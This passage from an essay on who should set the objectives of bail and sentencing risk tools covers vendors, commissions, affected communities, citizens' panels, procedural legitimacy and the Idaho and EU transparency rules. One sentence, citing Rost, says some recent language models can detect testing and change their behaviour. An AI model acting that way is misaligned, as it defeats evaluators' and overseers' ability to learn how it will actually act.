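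In practice, legislatures seldom use their right to set the goal. Virginia's legislature set a numerical target, but Parliament listed five purposes of sentencing without ranking them. Eaglin (2017) reports in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* that American lawmakers rarely give guidance on how to build a risk tool.

Judges have a different claim to set the goal, because they hear the defendant in person and give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. But Tiarks objects that English judges have no set procedure for choosing between the five purposes, so the choice may depend on a judge's politics, religion or prejudices. She gives the example of a man with no previous convictions who badly injured someone with a hammer. The first judge gave him a three-year community order with mental health treatment. In 2011 the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison, because he "deserved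 retributive punishment".

The hammer case also shows what judges can offer. The Court of Appeal stated which purpose it was putting first, and its decision changed one man's sentence. If a statewide tool gave rehabilitation too much weight, it might affect thousands of sentences before anyone noticed. However, a judge's authority to weigh the purposes for one offender does not obviously include authority to fix a weight for everybody. When a few county judges help choose the thresholds for a bail tool, they are acting more like legislators than judges.

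### Commissions and other experts

Rappaport argues that sentencing commissions should have the main power over punishment if its aim is utilitarian. He starts from that aim and asks which institution would pursue it most reliably.

Rappaport's argument draws on psychology. People seem to think more about overall consequences when they write general rules, are responsible for a whole system, and have time to reflect. In one study, public health professionals gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas than doctors, who treat one patient at a time. Judges, juries and often parole boards deal with individual offenders, while legislators respond to public anger. A commission writes general rules and has to consider society as a whole. He concludes that no existing institution has every skill the task requires, but that a well-designed commission comes much closer than the others.

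The psychological evidence is only suggestive, as Rappaport acknowledges, because people who already think about overall consequences may be more likely to choose a career in public health. The argument is also hard to use for deciding who sets the goal, because a legislature that picks a commission because it will be utilitarian has already chosen utilitarianism. A retributivist could use the same research to argue for juries, since people who face an individual offender are more likely to ask what he deserves.

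A commission therefore has a good claim to work out the details of a goal that somebody else has chosen. If legislators announce a utilitarian aim and ask a commission to pursue it, voters know who made the moral choice, but legislators who create a commission without stating its purpose may choose utilitarianism without meaning to. Rappaport quotes Franklin Zimring and his co-authors, who complain that commissions lack "any justifying ideology" and that their expertise is not connected to any wider theory of punishment.

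### Developers and vendors

The companies, universities and foundations that build risk tools know what the data can support, and nobody can build a tool without first defining its target variable. Eaglin shows how much policy these technical definitions contain. Developers of four tools gave different answers to the question of what counts as reoffending:

| Tool | What counts as reoffending | Period |
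|---|---|---|
| Ohio's risk tools | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year |
| COMPAS | Any new arrest, including for a misdemeanour | About 2 years |
| Pennsylvania's early design | A new arrest or, for people sentenced to prison, a return there for breaking the rules of release | 3 years |
| VRAG, a tool for predicting violence | A new charge for a violent offence | 5 years |

A woman arrested for shoplifting 18 months after her assessment would count as a reoffender under COMPAS and Pennsylvania's early design, but not under Ohio's tools or VRAG.

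Some of the reasons for these choices had little to do with punishment. Ohio's developers used arrests largely because later events, such as convictions, would have required a longer study. VRAG's research assistants decided which violent acts inside institutions would have led to charges if they had happened outside. Eaglin found no sign that developers had consulted state rules about which facts may affect a sentence, though they publish too little about their work for her to be certain.

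Developers also choose whose records to use and how often to count the same fact. The Pennsylvania commission's original data came from four of the state's 67 counties. In a Minnesota tool for sex offenders, six of the nine categories of risk factor concern criminal history, and a single event may count in several of them. Eaglin points out that mandatory penalties involve value judgements too, but anyone can read the statute to see which facts lead to which penalties, whereas a risk score does not show what its developers decided.

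Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that public officials usually do not examine the choices built into an AI tool before adopting it, because they treat the tool as a purchase rather than as policy. Most government AI tools come from outside suppliers, according to Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how American cities buy them. American purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. The rules for making policy, which call for expertise, public participation and stated reasons, mostly do not apply to purchases. A vendor's view of an acceptable risk can therefore become public policy without any official having considered it.

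Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for information about six kinds of algorithm. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial details of how developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

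In another example, Wisconsin had a right to decide how gender should affect a risk score, but in practice it seems to have left the decision to a company. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that the state had considered the matter before buying COMPAS. When Eric Loomis, who was disputing his sentence in Wisconsin, asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in risk scores raised "a serious constitutional question". He still advised the court not to take the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender.

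### The people the tool judges

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) says people should ask of any AI system whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A tool can do exactly what a court and a vendor want and still serve defendants badly. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the software have the least power to correct it.

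Okidegbe (2022), in *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?*, argues that power over bail algorithms should shift to the racially marginalised communities most affected by them. Governments often buy, build and supervise these tools without consulting those communities. The communities already have little influence over detention laws, and excluding them from decisions about the algorithms reduces their influence further.

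In a review for the online legal journal Jotwell, Jessica Eaglin describes Okidegbe's proposal that local governments set up bail reform commissions with power over whether to adopt an algorithm, how to use it and how to supervise it. Members would include Black people with direct experience of imprisonment or crime, and the rules would stop technical experts from dominating the commissions. Okidegbe thinks public hearings, focus groups and advisory boards are not enough, because officials can listen and still decide for themselves whether to have a tool at all. Pennsylvania's officials consulted the public at length but kept that decision.

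In *When They Hear Us*, Okidegbe is more hopeful about the technology and argues that an algorithm these communities designed might give them a democratic way to contest the harm that criminal justice does. They might, for instance, choose a much higher threshold for detention than a county's prosecutors would.

Some critics fear that involving ordinary people would lead to harsher punishment. Technical reformers may worry about accuracy, and judges may refuse to use a tool they distrust. A more serious difficulty is that people in the same neighbourhood have conflicting interests. One resident may have a son in jail, while another may be afraid of the man who burgled her flat. Including both people who have experienced crime and people who have experienced imprisonment partly addresses this, but somebody still has to choose who takes part.

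People with the most at stake have a strong claim to be heard, and perhaps to block a tool, but it is less clear that they are entitled to set a goal for everyone else. Eaglin draws a more radical conclusion, arguing that if so many people would reject Okidegbe's plan, then government by algorithm is incompatible with racial justice. The likely resistance is good evidence that officials do not want to share power, but it does not show that a tool would fail if they shared it.

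### Panels of ordinary citizens

The wider public can take part through a citizens' panel. Officials choose its members by lot, brief them over several days and ask them for a recommendation. Boston Review (2024) discusses a book by the politician Josh Simons, who argues that democratic legitimacy requires public participation at every stage, not just expert supervision. Panel members have time to study a trade-off that most voters will never hear about, and they do not have to worry about re-election.

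On the other hand, nobody elected the panel's members, and voters cannot remove them. The officials who write the question and choose the briefings may also influence the answer. Random selection can also leave out the people who matter most. If 2% of a county's adults have recently been in jail, a panel of 24 chosen purely by lot has a 62% chance of including none of them. Officials can reserve seats for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups deserve seats and how many, which is a smaller version of the problem the panel was supposed to solve.

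### Can a fair procedure make a disputed goal legitimate?

Every candidate has a partial claim, and people will continue to disagree about values whichever one decides. A common response is to rely on the procedure:

1. People disagree about how much each purpose of punishment should count, and more evidence will not end the disagreement soon.
2. Courts must sentence offenders anyway, and any pattern of sentences reflects some balance between the purposes.
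3. Being sure of the right balance does not entitle anyone to impose it, because people on the other side are equally sure.
4. People who disagree about the balance can still agree on a fair way to choose it.
5. If the procedure gives everyone an equal say and a proper hearing, the losers have a reason to accept the result, since nobody treated their judgement as worth less than anyone else's.
6. Therefore, a goal that comes from such a procedure is legitimate, even for people who think it is wrong.

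In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) apply a version of this argument to algorithms. They point out that societies have never managed to specify the correct punishment for every convicted person, but have set rules for deciding it rather than handing the choice to an all-powerful judge or dictator. A constitution sets out who can change the law on punishment and by what steps. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors want similar rules for algorithms whose goals are too complicated to write down in full or too controversial for people to agree on.

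One example is WeBuildAI, a system for deciding who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity that runs the scheme all have some voting power. Each participant can let the software learn a model of their preferences or write the model themselves. Under this method, the rules for who votes and how are fixed, but the participants decide questions such as how much weight to give need relative to distance.

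The assumption that people can agree on a procedure is weak. Someone has to decide who votes, how to count the votes and who writes the options, and the counting method alone can change the winner. Letting people vote on the method doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose the rules for that vote too.

A defender can reply that a procedure helps as long as people disagree about it less than they disagree about the goal. This is plausible if they choose the procedure in advance for many future decisions, since they cannot easily predict whom it will favour. It is less plausible if a county writes the rules after everyone knows which threshold each side wants. In practice, most countries end the regress with a constitution that few living people voted for.

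#### A majority for cruelty

Suppose that 70% of voters decide to give offenders' suffering no weight. A program then looks for the cheapest way to deter burglary and recommends flogging. Everybody had an equal vote and a proper hearing, so the procedural argument seems to imply that the goal is legitimate.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that democratic agreement does not guarantee sound values, and that the legitimacy of a process is separate from the quality of the norms it produces. One of their examples is that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe children need physical punishment. They want AI systems to be accurate, honest and lawful whatever the majority prefers, and to adapt to people's differing values only within those limits.

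Kazeev and Phan's general point is right, but their limits would not prevent the flogging. The program could forecast burglaries accurately, describe its goal honestly and apply a flogging law to everyone alike. They use "lawfulness" mainly to mean predictable rules that officials apply uniformly, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They are also writing about AI systems in general, not punishment.

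A better limit follows from the procedural argument itself, which holds that everyone should have an equal say because each person counts as much as any other. A goal that gives some people's suffering no weight contradicts that premise, so a majority cannot use the argument to defend it. This is a reason to put a ban on cruel punishment beyond the reach of an ordinary vote, as the US constitution does. The limit clearly rules out a weight of zero. It is less clear whether it rules out low weights, such as the one-fortieth that Stevenson and Mayson found implicit in detaining the highest-risk defendants, so people still have to argue about whether those are right.

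#### Prisoners who cannot vote

In Britain and most US states, people serving prison sentences cannot vote. If having an equal say is what gives people a reason to accept a result, a procedure that leaves prisoners out gives them no such reason. People who fear burglary can vote despite their interest in long sentences, so a selfish interest in short ones, which supporters of the ban may cite, is not a good reason to exclude prisoners.

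Giving prisoners the vote would not solve the whole problem. If they made up 1% of the electorate, they could change the result only when the vote was very close. They would also need a hearing and the right to challenge a goal in court, neither of which depends on how many prisoners there are.

Including prisoners might not change the weights much. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, people who had been in jail weighed jail against crime much as other people did. If that holds more widely, the main reason to include prisoners is that the decision binds them, not that they would choose a different goal.

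#### Goals too technical to debate

Few voters have an opinion on whether an algorithm should minimise absolute errors or squared errors, but anyone can debate the question behind that choice, which is whether one large injustice is worse than two smaller ones. Suppose that one program keeps a single prisoner four months too long, while another keeps two prisoners two months too long each. The programs are equally bad if the designer counts absolute errors, because each total is four months. With squared errors, the first scores 16 and the second 8, so a designer minimising squared errors would choose the second.

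Mulligan and Bamberger recommend "contestable design", in which a system shows its users the settings that involve value judgements and lets them revise those settings while it is in use. A bail tool, for example, might show a county how many more people it would jail, and how many offences it would prevent, if the risk threshold for detention fell from 20% to 10%. Officials can present many technical choices this way if they are willing to do the work.

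This works less well for a language model, which has no list of weights to disclose. Rost adds that some recent models can detect when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's internal data may not reveal how it will act. For a simple tool such as COMPAS, the main obstacle is commercial secrecy, which disclosure could remove. If officials cannot find out what goal a system pursues, the public cannot authorise that goal, even through a fair vote.

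### What a fair process would require

The arguments for participation and fair procedure suggest six practical requirements:

- The responsible body publishes the objective, weights and thresholds, with their likely consequences in plain language.
- It gives reasons for choosing them over the alternatives.
- It holds a hearing while the people affected can still change the outcome.
- A defendant can appeal against the use of the tool as well as against errors in the data.
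- The goal lapses on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.
- A public body can withdraw the tool, and the contract with the vendor allows this.

Rost thinks compulsory disclosure would deal with most of the legitimacy problem in sentencing, and that a structured right to challenge the tools would deal with much of the rest. He thinks ordinary administrative law could provide both.

Parts of this list are already law. In 2019, Idaho's legislature passed Section 19-1910 of the Idaho Code, which covers risk tools used before trial. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers a wider range of systems. It imposes extra duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law.

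| Requirement | Idaho | EU, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Published objective and weights | The public can inspect the data and documents behind a tool | Developers must record what the system optimises for, but mainly for regulators |
| Reasons for the goal | Not required | Developers must record the reasons for their main design choices |
| Public hearing before adoption | Not required | Not required |
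| Appeal | Defendants can see the data and calculations behind their scores | People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision |
| Expiry date | None | None, though developers must monitor the system in use |
| Power to withdraw | Not covered | Regulators can order it if a system breaks the rules |

Idaho's law also stops developers from using trade secrecy to withhold this information from a defendant, which would have helped Loomis in Wisconsin. The European duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU institutions have moved to postpone them to December 2027 for systems of this kind, so defendants probably cannot rely on them in late 2026.

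Neither law makes anyone defend the goal in public before a court starts using the tool. Mulligan and Bamberger think American administrative law could fill this gap. Courts can already strike down a federal agency's policy as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reach it through a reasoned process, and they would apply the same test to important design choices. One objection is that a small county cannot hold a full policy inquiry every time it buys software. Mulligan and Bamberger would require this process only for choices that involve value judgements or restrict officials' later discretion, and would have a central team of government technologists provide the expertise.

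### Decisions that should have no automated objective

Some critics think that for certain decisions nobody should set an automated objective, however fair the procedure. One reason is that a hearing gives the defendant a chance to change the judge's mind about what the sentence should achieve, as well as about the facts. Suppose a judge intends to make an example of a burglar, and then learns that he has apologised to the householder and is paying for the damage. She may decide that reparation now matters more than deterrence. A program with fixed weights can count the payment, but nothing the burglar says can change the weights.

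Eaglin (2019), in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, adds that risk tools shift public debate about punishment from race, class and power to risk, and that people lose the language they would need to object to mass imprisonment. A campaigner who asks why a state imprisons so many people may find that officials will discuss only whether the tool's forecasts are accurate. The change Eaglin warns of would be gradual and hard to measure, and the years of protest over COMPAS suggest that people have not lost that language yet.

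Human judges also have goals, which they may never state and may apply unfairly, as Virginia's harsher sentences for black defendants suggest. Keeping software out of the courtroom would leave such patterns in place and might make them harder to find.

A court can use software to check judges without letting it recommend sentences. A program could compare past sentences and flag a judge who sentences black burglars more harshly than white ones. Somebody would still have to set the program's goal by defining fairness, but its mistakes would first affect judges, who could respond to them, rather than people facing prison.

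The case for leaving a decision to people is stronger when more is at stake. Almost everyone agrees with the goal of texting defendants to remind them of their court dates, and a mistaken message does little harm. Setting the length of a prison sentence is different, because people disagree deeply about its purpose and nobody can give back the time. European law draws one such line in the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act still allows some tools that also use other information.

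A legislature could also try to limit the danger by allowing a tool to recommend only release or a lighter sentence. In principle, a mistake by such a tool could not put anybody in prison. Virginia's experience suggests that this protection is incomplete, because judges there became harsher towards offenders when the tool made no recommendation.
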